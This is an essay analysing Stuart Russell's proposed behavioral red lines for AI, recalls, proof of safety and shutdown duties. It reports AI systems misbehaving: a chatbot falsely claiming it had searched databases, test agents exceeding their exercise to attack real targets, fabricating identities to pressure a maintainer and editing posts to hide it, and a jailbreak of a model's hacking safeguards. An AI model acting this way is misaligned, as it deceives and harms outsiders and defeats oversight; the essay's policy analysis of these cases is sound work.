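Inspectors could enforce both rules by examining the product to see whether a computer controls a weapon or whether a website tells visitors that they are talking to a chatbot. People who break either rule usually do so deliberately, whereas a developer whose model defames a stranger usually did not intend it and may not know that it happened. Regulators therefore need rules about how systems behave as well as rules about design and use.

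### Why behaviors and not types of system

Banning dangerous kinds of AI system would be simpler, but Russell had no criterion for identifying the ones that would threaten human existence. He added that nobody could define "precursor systems" either, meaning those whose further development might lead to such a threat. The lack of a definition counts against most licensing thresholds, including the limits on computing power that Altman and Bengio had suggested, because they are meant to identify precursor systems.

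Congress also could not require a safe design. Developers could make a trained model behave better, for example by having people rank its answers, but Russell compared these methods with nuclear reactors that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". The remaining option was to list things that no system should do, whatever its design or purpose. According to Gu, Russell explained in Hong Kong in 2025 that general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways for anyone to define safety easily, but that a government can still list particular acts it wants to rule out.

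Russell called the rules "necessary but not sufficient conditions for safety". Another part of his testimony describes a danger they would miss. Hundreds of millions of people might use chatbots every day, and if the chatbots had picked up the habit of persuading, they might slowly make the public more hostile to China and a nuclear war more likely. They could do this without copying themselves, hacking anything, libeling anyone or mentioning a pathogen.

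Russell thought the list was useful despite these large gaps, because developers could not obey it without learning to predict and control their systems. He expected it to force research that would later help make AI provably safe. He developed the idea with eight co-authors in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), where they argued that a good rule should be hard to satisfy, "well beyond simple output filters". For example, a filter that stopped a chatbot from printing certain names would prevent some false accusations, but it would not make the developer any better at controlling the chatbot.

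This assumes that what a developer learns from preventing one behavior will help with the others, which may not be true. A company could suppress each listed behavior with a separate patch and still understand very little about the system. Russell gave no evidence for the assumption, and the case for including a harm like defamation on a list about human control depends on it.

### False accusations

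Russell cited three people whom ChatGPT had falsely accused: an American law professor supposedly found guilty of sexual harassment, an Australian mayor supposedly convicted of paying bribes, and a radio host who was suing OpenAI when Russell testified.

The accusations arose because an LLM produces plausible text whether or not it has the facts, a fault that affects everything it writes. Russell described a medical researcher who asked ChatGPT for a summary of the side effects of opioids and received precise figures with four references. Three did not support the figures, and the fourth did not exist. When the researcher asked about the missing article, ChatGPT replied that it had searched academic databases for it, although it had no internet access at the time. Invented material about a real person's conduct can be libelous even if nobody intended it to be.

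The radio host, Mark Walters, lost on 19 May 2025, when Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the lawsuit as apparently the first of its kind. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint in an unrelated case, and it wrongly stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be inaccurate, and the journalist admitted that he had not believed the accusation (Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, 2025). Walters was also a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the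 statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The judge found that he could not prove this, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025).

Whether ChatGPT broke Russell's rule depends on what "defame" means. It defamed a real man in the everyday sense, by attributing an invented crime to him, but not in the legal sense, because the court considered what the reader believed and what the company knew. A regulator who adopted the legal meaning would have to accept that a warning notice can make a forbidden output permissible. Russell had rejected this kind of defense at the hearing, when he said that a label on enriched uranium would not excuse the company that sold it. But a regulator who counted every false and damaging statement as defamation would have had to remove ChatGPT and probably all its competitors in 2023, a consequence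 Russell seems to have accepted.

There is less doubt about who was responsible. The journalist had asked only for a summary, so the fault lay with the system and the company that supplied it. The fault was harder to notice. The journalist could judge the claim because he was working on the case, but Walters could not see what a chatbot had written in someone else's session. An agency would have the same difficulty, because most false accusations would appear in private conversations that only the user and the developer can read. Nobody would report them unless the user doubted the answer and complained.

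### Help with weapons

On weapons, Russell relied on a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which students questioned several chatbots. Within an hour the chatbots had named four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and given advice on how to obtain and make them. The researchers concluded that developers' existing training methods did not keep such expertise from people who wanted to cause mass death. Russell also cited a program for discovering medicines that its developers had changed to look for poisons. It proposed forty thousand toxic molecules in less than six hours.

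The chatbots in the MIT exercise broke Russell's rule as he worded it. He had written that systems that "provide guidance" on biological weapons could not stay on the market, and the chatbots gave students such guidance. But the exercise did not test whether a student could have acted on it. Much of biology is useful for both medicine and weapons, and a paragraph that teaches a beginner a great deal may contain nothing new to a virologist.

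Later versions of the rule tried to set a threshold. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that Russell helped to convene. It would forbid systems that "substantially increase" someone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. This is closer to what matters, but nobody can tell whether a chatbot crosses the threshold just by reading its answer. Testers would have to compare what people of a given skill can do with and without the system, and they cannot let volunteers finish designing a weapon.

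By 2025 the companies were unsure whether their models had reached such a threshold. In May of that year Anthropic put its new model, Claude Opus 4, under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice that much. Both companies released their products with added protections meant to block dangerous answers.

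Whether these products complied with the rule depends on who has to prove it. A regulator who had to demonstrate substantial help would have had no case against either company. Russell held that the provider must show that its system meets the safety criteria: "If that's not possible, so be it." On that view, the companies' uncertainty about the models would have barred release unless they showed that the protections worked.

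It is also hard to say who breaks the rule once a developer has published a model's parameters. In October 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that leaving dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that someone who trained the model further could possibly undo it. Such a model might comply with the rule when released and break it a month later, after a stranger has trained it further. An agency could blame the stranger, who supplied the missing knowledge, or the developer, who could have expected it. Russell's sentence about systems that provide guidance does not settle which of them is responsible.

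### Breaking into computers

In July 2026 a test at the same British institute led to a real case of attempted intrusion. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, worked on a hacking exercise in simulated networks. The staff had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

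In the most serious run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers and created false identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. After someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

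By the strictest reading, the agent did not break Russell's rule, since it never got into the system it was attacking. The Beijing statement would not cover it either, because its rule on cyberattacks covers only those that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The attack failed because the human maintainer was cautious, and a less careful one might have approved the code. A sensible rule would have to cover attempts, because a regulator who had to wait for a successful attack would learn of the danger only after someone had been harmed.

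The instructions were partly at fault. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but the instructions also didn't require them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. Anthropic could fairly object that AISI tested the model without its filters, a version no customer could buy. A regulator might answer that the filters had been hiding a tendency in the model, and that anyone who steals the model or gets past its filters has the unfiltered version.

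The agents may have thought the whole thing was a simulation. In its first report, AISI described the evidence as mixed and could not say when the agents had understood that they were acting in the real world. In October 2026, AISI published a closer examination of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. A rule about behavior applies either way, because an agent that mistakes real people for part of a simulation can still harm them.

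The facts were much easier to establish than in the Walters case. AISI had complete records of what the agents did, and GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the actions violated its terms. The activity began on 25 July, but the institute's security team did not notice unusual traffic leaving its systems until the 28th, when it stopped the runs within an hour. An ordinary company, with weaker monitoring and no reason to expect an attack, might have noticed much later or not at all.

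### "This is no excuse"

Critics can object that Russell's list mixes questions of fact, such as whether an AI system has copied itself to another computer, with questions that depend on context. Defamation depends on whether a statement is true, who hears it and local law, and helping to make a weapon depends on what the user already knew and wanted. Russell and his co-authors conceded most of this in the World Economic Forum article. They wanted red lines to be clear, obviously justified and valid everywhere, and admitted that neither their own examples on weapons and defamation nor discrimination met these criteria.

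The contrast is real but less sharp than it looks. Companies run more copies of their models as they gain customers, which nobody objects to, so a rule against copying needs an exception for copies that people have authorized. Russell's testimony did not mention one. The Beijing statement bans copying "without explicit human approval and assistance", and in 2025 Russell spoke of replication "without permission". Hacking also depends on permission, since the agents at AISI were supposed to attack only the simulated network. A company can record permission in advance for an inspector to check later, but no record will show how much a user knew about virology before opening a chatbot.

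In his opening statement, Russell predicted that developers would say they could not prevent these behaviors because LLMs have no notion of truth and are only trying to help. He replied, "This is no excuse." That is a good answer to their argument. Regulators do not let an airline fly an unsafe plane just because safe planes are hard to build, and a developer that cannot control its product can decide not to sell it.

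It does not answer the other difficulty, though, which is that a company may be willing to obey and still be unable to find out what counts as defamation or as substantial help with a weapon. The company cannot remove that uncertainty by trying harder. Lawmakers have to define the terms, and until they do, officials will decide case by case which systems to ban. This objection seems to me stronger than the technical one, and it applies to two of the four behaviors Russell called unacceptable.

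### How the list came to be called "red lines"

Russell's written statement uses the word "unacceptable"; the phrase "red lines" appears neither there nor in the transcript of the hearing. He used the phrase seven weeks later, on 12 September 2023, at the CogX technology festival in London, where he proposed that governments around the world set red lines against behaviors such as self-replication and hacking. He complained that the United States and Britain had "no red lines whatsoever", according to Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*.

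The term then entered international discussions. In October 2023 Russell, Bengio and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park in England. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reported that the participants called for policies to prevent "unacceptable risks". The group adopted the statement on red lines at its meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They also discussed it with senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

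Russell later told reporters that his behavioral red lines came out of these dialogues, but he had already named the main ones in his testimony, before the dialogues began. The Beijing list differs from his. It keeps copying, cyberattacks and weapons, and drops defamation and secrets. It adds systems that improve themselves without approval, seek power, or mislead their designers and regulators about whether they might cross the other lines. The ban on deception is probably the most useful addition, because every other rule depends on tests that a deceptive system could defeat. The scientists generally kept the dangers that every government has reason to fear and left out those that courts handle differently from country to country.

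In the World Economic Forum article of March 2025, Russell and his co-authors again included defamation, as one of nine examples. They distinguished unacceptable uses, which are human conduct, from unacceptable behaviors, which a system must avoid even when a user asks for them. For example, an AI assistant must not spy on people through their webcams, even if that would help with a legitimate request. They also turned some of the testimony's separate rules into behaviors. The right to know became a ban on impersonating a human, and the ban on killing became a ban on physical attacks, with a possible exception for authorized military use. Russell and his co-authors stressed that they were not recommending that lawmakers adopt every item.

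Later that year Russell's center helped to organize the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call doesn't list forbidden behaviors. This made it easier to sign and postponed the argument about what to forbid, which soon resumed. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes notable support among experts for red lines on large-scale manipulation and the safety of children, including systems that encourage self-harm. These harms, like defamation, depend heavily on context. Russell had not put self-harm on his list in 2023, although he mentioned that OpenAI had a rule about it.

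Russell kept pressing governments, and in Paris in February 2026 he said that the behavior of AI systems in tests was sending "flashing warning signals" (The Star, *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says*, 2026). In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Even if they do, the framework may come almost a year after the deadline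 in the call for red lines.

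## Removing systems from the market and proving them fit to return

Banning certain behaviors has little effect unless companies face consequences when their systems break the rules. Russell proposed recalling those systems, and he expected recalls to protect the public and change how companies build AI.

### From a broken rule to a return

Russell's written testimony, opening statement and answer to Blumenthal together describe one recall procedure. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a real mayor took bribes. Somebody reports it, because an agency cannot act on a conversation it has never seen. The agency orders the company to withdraw the chatbot immediately, and may also fine it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, the system then stays off the market until the company "can demonstrate that it will never do that again", which means permanently if the company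 cannot.

Russell's procedure does not rank violations by seriousness, require a minimum number of incidents, or make allowances for developers that had taken care, so a single libel would be enough to remove a system from the market.

He also left open what the company must withdraw. Developers sell the same model under several names, and other businesses build products on it. If the agency recalled only the chatbot, the faulty model would keep running in customer-service and legal software. If it recalled the model, it would also shut down products that defame no one, such as a program that sorts invoices. The wider recall makes sense for break-ins, since any product with internet access might do the same, but it seems excessive for defamation. A statute would need to settle this and provide a fast appeal, because a company that wins its case after a year may have lost all its customers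 by then.

### Reporting incidents

Russell told Blumenthal that for a compulsory recall "there has to be that reporting step happening first". No such step existed in 2023, and Blumenthal observed that an AI company could discover an alarming failure and keep it secret. Like the others, Amodei favored a duty to report, and he saw no conflict between it and innovation. Anthropic was already testing a way to warn other AI companies about biological risks, though he noted that this differed from telling the public.

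But a harsh recall gives a company a good reason to keep quiet about defects. At General Motors, for example, some engineers knew about a faulty ignition switch for about a decade. The switch could shut off a moving car and disable its airbags, and the company's compensation fund eventually linked it to 124 deaths. American carmakers must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, but when General Motors recalled the cars in 2014, the car safety agency could fine it at most $35 million for the delay.

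Aviation regulators deal with the problem partly by rewarding honesty. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually escape the penalty. An AI law could likewise punish companies heavily for hiding an incident and treat them more mildly for reporting one. Russell's recall leaves no room for milder treatment, because a company loses its product whether it reports the violation itself or an outsider exposes it. Congress could keep automatic withdrawal for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, but let a company that promptly reports a libel keep its system on sale while repairing it. This would weaken the threat, but the agency would probably hear about many more failures.

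### Why Russell expected recalls to pay for research

Russell made the main argument for recall when Blumenthal asked whether people could develop defenses against AI systems that escape control, and whether a new agency should work on them. Russell agreed that it should, but said that no government agency could match the companies' resources. He estimated that start-ups pursuing human-level AI were receiving roughly $10 billion a month. He said that compulsory recall would direct that money toward safety. A recall can put a company out of business, so companies would have a strong incentive to understand how their systems work or, if they can't, to redesign them until they do.

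The argument has three premises: companies far outspend public research, a recall can ruin a company, and fear of ruin will lead companies to spend money on understanding their AI systems.

The spending gap is real, though Russell's figures varied. The estimate in his written testimony comes to just under $7 billion a month. The National Science Foundation had a little over $800 million a month for all the sciences it supports, so the ratio was somewhere between eight and twelve to one. The gap has grown since. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company spent well over $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centers for AI.

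A recall can cost a company far more than a fine. A product that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day, as in a 2025 Senate bill, would take less than 4 percent of that, and the company could keep selling while it contested the fine. A recall would stop all of the product's revenue. After 30 days, the fine would have cost $30 million and the recall about $820 million, not counting later sales lost to competitors.

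Even so, large companies can survive very expensive withdrawals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, and did not let it fly again for 20 months. Boeing put its costs at around $20 billion. It still had income from other aircraft and military contracts, and airlines could not easily buy elsewhere. An AI start-up with a single family of models has no other business to rely on, and its customers can quickly switch to a competitor. A company like Google could lose a chatbot and continue on its other income. The threat of ruin is therefore stronger against specialists like OpenAI and Anthropic than against the giants that Hawley worried about most.

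Managers must also believe that a recall could happen to them. Suppose a six-month recall would cost $5 billion. If they put the chance of a recall at 10 percent, it is worth spending up to $500 million to avoid it. If they put the chance at one in a thousand, it is worth spending only $5 million, which pays for a handful of researchers. Their estimate depends partly on how likely the agency is to discover a violation and partly on how willing it is to order a recall. Officials will hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and banks use every day, so the threat probably fades as a product becomes more successful.

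The last premise is the weakest. A company that fears withdrawal can put a filter on the output, fight the order in court, or lobby to shorten the list of forbidden behaviors, all of which are cheaper than understanding its system. If anything rules these out, it is the condition for returning to the market. If the agency accepts a filter, the company will build one. Russell's argument therefore relies less on the withdrawal than on how strictly officials judge the proof that a system is fit to return.

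A company may be unable to meet a strict condition for returning its system to the market. The FAA could check Boeing's repair because engineers had worked out why the planes crashed: flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Nobody in 2023 could have explained in comparable detail why a language model accused the wrong man. If such an explanation takes ten years of research, the company will run out of money first, and its investors will have little reason to pay for the rest. Russell would have accepted that result, because he thought such a company should build a different kind of system or none. Someone who thinks that LLMs bring large benefits, and that their faults will gradually shrink without anyone fully explaining them, would see it as a ban on a useful technology.

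### Who has to prove what

Russell wrote that in nuclear power, aviation and medicine, providers must show that a product meets set safety criteria before anyone can sell it. He also included sandwiches, because food safety experts had assured him that far more rules applied to them than to AI.

The burden of proof decides who loses when evidence is missing. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI could not tell how much their models would help someone make a weapon. Companies usually know far more about their products than regulators do, which is a good reason to make them produce the evidence. But a company can't meet the burden if nobody has invented a way to produce that evidence.

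At the hearing, Russell used nuclear reactors to illustrate what proving safety involves. As he recalled, a design originally had to limit major core accidents to one per reactor every 10,000 years. The requirement later tightened to one in a million years, then one in 10 million. With 400 reactors operating, the first limit would mean an accident somewhere in the world about every 25 years, and the last about every 25,000 years.

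Nobody can watch a reactor for 10 million years, so engineers calculate the figure from the parts. If a cooling pump fails once in every thousand times operators need it, and a second pump fails equally rarely and for unrelated reasons, both will fail once in a million times. The calculation holds only if the failures are unrelated. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded the backup generators along with much else. By 2023, the world's power reactors had together run for about 19,000 years, and at least five cores had melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or roughly one for every 4,000 years of operation. Those were older designs, but the record is a reason to be careful with calculated safety.

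Russell credited the progress to scientific understanding of materials, designs and redundancy, and said that the understanding of AI systems was in its infancy. In 2023, an AI developer could not list the parts of a model that had to fail before it libeled someone, or say how often each part failed. The developer could only run the model many times and count the libelous outputs.

### What "never" demands

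Repeated tests without a failure can show that failures are rare. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Statisticians conventionally set the upper bound on *p* at the value that would give *n* straight passes only a 5 percent chance. Solving e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

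| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures a day across a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |
| About 1.1 trillion | 1 in 365 billion | 1 a year |

A billion uses a day is a modest assumption, since OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts daily. The bound is a ceiling, so a system that passes three million tests may be perfect. But its developer could not justifiably tell a regulator that it would never fail, because the results are also consistent with a thousand libels a day.

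Making the tests meet the formula's assumptions is much harder than paying for them. If a test costs one cent, including an automatic check of the answer, three billion tests cost $30 million, about what the $10 billion product earns in a day. But the tests have to resemble real use, and nobody knows in advance what a billion people will type. A thousand rewordings of one question do not count as a thousand independent tests. The checker has to detect every failure, which for defamation requires knowing the truth about every person the chatbot mentions. The count also starts again with each update to the model.

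The formula does not hold for deliberate misuse. A person who finds a wording that gets around the safeguards can reuse and share it, so a failure that happens once in a million ordinary conversations can happen nearly every time someone uses that wording.

Read literally, "never" is stricter than the nuclear rule Russell admired, which allows one accident every 10 million years. He told Blumenthal that he favored approaches with mathematical guarantees over those that offer only best efforts, and a proof could in principle cover every possible input. But a proof would need an exact definition of the forbidden act, and self-copying is closer to having one than libel is. For some behaviors, a developer can also base its case on where the system runs. For example, a model on a computer with no outside connection cannot copy itself to another computer over the internet, whatever happens inside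 the model.

For the rest, lawmakers would have to choose a tolerable failure rate. They might accept one false accusation in ten million conversations if it could be corrected quickly. They could hardly accept a similar rate for help with a pathogen, because one success might cause a catastrophe, and testing alone could not show that the risk was low enough.

### How American recalls work now

Russell's plan would be much harsher than the recall powers that federal agencies already have.

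| Product | What the agency needs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Evidence of a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, or a breach of a safety standard | The maker must notify owners and offer a free repair, a replacement or a refund |
| Food | A reasonable probability of contamination or an undeclared allergen that could kill or seriously harm people | The company gets a chance to recall the food voluntarily, then a hearing, then an order |
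| Medical devices | A reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm | The maker must stop distribution and warn users, and gets a hearing before the agency orders a recall |
| AI systems, in Russell's plan | One instance of a listed behavior | The developer must withdraw the system at once and prove that the behavior will not recur |

In the first three cases the agency has to make the argument, and the company only has to carry out the remedy. Officials seldom use their full powers. In 2011 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to order food recalls, but the agency did not use it until 2018, when it ordered a company to recall herbal products that contained salmonella. Companies generally recall products themselves, partly because they know the agency could force them to.

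A recall also does not always take the product out of use. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla sent the cars new software, and owners kept driving them. Four months later the car safety agency opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because updated cars were still crashing. Under Russell's rule, Tesla would have had to show that the update worked before anyone could use Autopilot again.

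Amodei's position at the hearing was closer to the Tesla model. He thought the best outcome was for tests to catch dangers before release. But because the science of measurement was still immature, he expected developers to test a system and wrongly conclude it was safe at least once, and perhaps repeatedly. He therefore wanted a way to recall systems "or modify­ing things" afterwards. Modification is often enough for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. But it is a poor remedy when the developer doesn't know what went wrong, because the modified system may have the same fault in a form that no one has tested.

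Blumenthal also supported recalls, but as Connecticut's attorney general he had been frustrated that many consumers did nothing when a company recalled a product, and he said that "there have to be teeth to it". Car recalls have the same problem, since a quarter or more of recalled vehicles typically never get repaired. Recalling an AI service is easier because the company can switch the model off for everyone within minutes, without users having to return anything. The enforcement Blumenthal wanted, a "cop on the AI beat", would therefore focus on making companies obey and judging when their systems may return.

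### When governments have taken AI services offline

Italy had tried something similar four months before the hearing. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and some of their payment details. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority then set conditions for ChatGPT's return, including clearer information about how personal data was used, an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used in training.

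The authority also wanted people to be able to correct false statements about themselves. OpenAI replied that this was not yet technically possible and offered to delete the information instead. ChatGPT was back on 28 April. The authority had removed a very popular AI service and won real changes, but it let the service return while it could still make false statements about people, a fault that Russell would soon put on his list of unacceptable behaviors.

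The closest American case came in June 2026 and involved Amodei's own company. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later a US government order forced it to disable both (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the security concern in detail. It barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.

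The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors (Masnick, 2026), and it also sells its own AI models. Outsiders can supply the reports that a recall depends on, but an agency that acts on them will have to consider what each informant might gain.

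This resembled Russell's procedure in that a report led to immediate withdrawal, but the legal basis was different. No published rule defined what Fable 5 must not do. The government instead used its power over exports, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes as an escalation in the use of such controls. Export controls restrict who may use a product, so if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept selling the same model, with the same weakness, to Americans.

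The order drew a wave of criticism, according to Digital Journal's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026). Anthropic objected that probably no developer could make a model fully resistant to such tricks, and that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Russell had rejected a similar defense in 2023. Anthropic had a better argument in its test results, which showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if the results are right, the government withdrew one product and left others on sale that could do the same thing. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute.

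According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks risky requests. The classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Government researchers tested the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls on social media, GovConWire reported, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

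By the 3/*n* rule, 300 clean tests would support a figure of 99 percent, which is well short of "never" and covers only one technique. Much therefore depends on what "that" means in Russell's condition. If it means the particular trick, a company can satisfy a lenient regulator within weeks. If it means helping anyone break into a computer, Anthropic could not have met the condition, because the company expected people to find more ways around its safeguards.

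The episode is also a test of Russell's prediction about research, but only a partial one, because the withdrawal was short and the government did not demand proof that Anthropic understood its model. Anthropic responded to the loss of its best product with a filter, round-the-clock monitoring of reported weaknesses and earlier access for government testers. These are sensible precautions, but they do not amount to understanding the model.

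Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each way around a model's safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first measure, so a recall law built on this scale might have left Fable 5 on sale. A scale like this would fix the bluntness of Russell's plan, but a regulator should not let the companies alone decide how severe a flaw must be to require withdrawal.

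Withdrawals also hurt the people who use a service. According to *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026), a new Chinese rule made ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent pull their AI companion apps in July 2026, and users grieved for the characters they had lost. Russell wrote in 2023 that millions of people relied on chatbots as their main emotional contact, which left them vulnerable to a software update. An immediate recall would cut them off without warning. That harm is worth accepting to stop a system that is breaking into computers, but for slower harms a regulator could give users some notice.

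### Copies that nobody can call back

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security barred civilian federal agencies from buying or using products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because sensitive data might reach Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*). The order can remove DeepSeek's products from the government's own computers, but DeepSeek has published the parameters of its main models, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running them.

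A recall law would have some effect on a model released for download. An agency could order the developer to take the files down, and American websites and cloud companies to stop offering them. This would keep the model away from most businesses and casual users, but it would not remove copies on private machines or on servers abroad.

Russell's incentive argument also fails here. A recall deters a company by cutting off income from a product, but a developer that gives its model away may have little income to lose. A strict recall law could even make publishing more attractive, because the agency could shut down a model that runs only on the company's servers but could not stop people from using a published one. Congress could respond by requiring stricter proof before publication or, as Russell suggested for open models, by making developers liable for later harm. Neither would help with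 copies already in circulation. Russell thought that policing the spread of software was essentially impossible, and he looked for a solution in the computers that run it.

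## Shutdown mechanisms and computers that run only approved software

A recall depends on a company obeying an order, which may take too long if an AI system is already spreading to other people's computers. Russell's written proposal includes a separate duty for that situation, the termination obligation. It would require a provider to build in a "demonstrably effective" way to stop the system, any copies of it, and any "derived active artefacts", meaning things the system has made that are still running. The provider would have to use this mechanism when it detects certain conditions, such as the system copying itself.

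A recall ends the sale of a product, while the termination duty stops a system that is running. Suppose a company uses an AI agent only in its own laboratory. The company would have nothing to recall, but it would have to shut the agent down if the agent copied itself to an outside server. A chatbot that libels a mayor would be subject to recall but not to the termination duty. The termination duty also sets no minimum time that a system must stay off, so without a recall the company could restart it an hour later.

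### Guidelines and safety brakes

The guidelines that Russell credited to the Center for AI and Digital Policy are the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, which The Public Voice coalition issued in Brussels in October 2018. The final wording, which Think Digital Partners (2018) reproduced, requires an institution to terminate its AI system "if human control of the system is no longer possible". Taken literally, this requirement applies too late, because switching a system off is itself a form of control. A draft from the month before, published by EPIC, a privacy group, required termination if the institution "will lose control of the system". Under that wording, the institution would have had to act earlier, but only if it could predict the loss. Russell's version avoids both problems because the provider has to build the shutdown mechanism in advance, and the trigger is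 an event that monitoring software could detect.

Blumenthal told the witnesses that Microsoft called the same requirement "safety brakes", but Microsoft's proposal was narrower. It covered AI systems that control critical infrastructure. Microsoft's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* gives the electrical grid, water system and city traffic as examples. According to ExecutiveGov's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on 5-Point Blueprint for Public Governance of AI*, the government would decide which systems needed brakes, and operators would have to check that the brakes worked. Microsoft's rule depends on where an AI system is used, while Russell's depends on what the system does. A chatbot that copied itself across the internet would fall outside Microsoft's rule unless it also ran something like a water supply. Microsoft's rule would cover a program that opened the wrong valves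 in a water supply, but Russell's would cover it only if it also met one of his conditions.

Amodei told Blumenthal that such a requirement made a lot of sense, although he spent most of his answer on testing and recalls. Nobody at the hearing discussed how a company would prove that its switch worked.

### Three systems to switch off

A hosted chatbot is the easiest AI system to stop, because the company runs it on computers it controls and can halt every copy. The company can also rehearse the shutdown in front of an inspector. Programs the chatbot has written are harder to stop, because users run them on their own machines. The company could not find them all, and few people would want it to stop them all. A workable law would cover only what the system had started without a person's approval. It would also need to account for customers who depend on the system, since a hospital that lost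 its software without warning might have no backup ready.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off users' copies, because the parameters are a file of numbers and each user chooses the program that runs them. A developer could train the model to stop whenever it received a secret phrase, but a user could block the phrase or train the response away. The developer therefore could not show that the mechanism was effective on every copy, so Russell's duty, read strictly, would ban open-weight models, a consequence he did not mention.

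An agent that has spread to other machines is the hardest to shut down, though much depends on which parts have spread. An agent usually consists of a small program that sends requests to a large model and carries out the responses. If the small program is running on a hundred hacked computers but the model is still on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off all the copies by blocking their requests. The computers' owners would still have to deal with any ordinary scripts, stolen passwords and back doors left behind.

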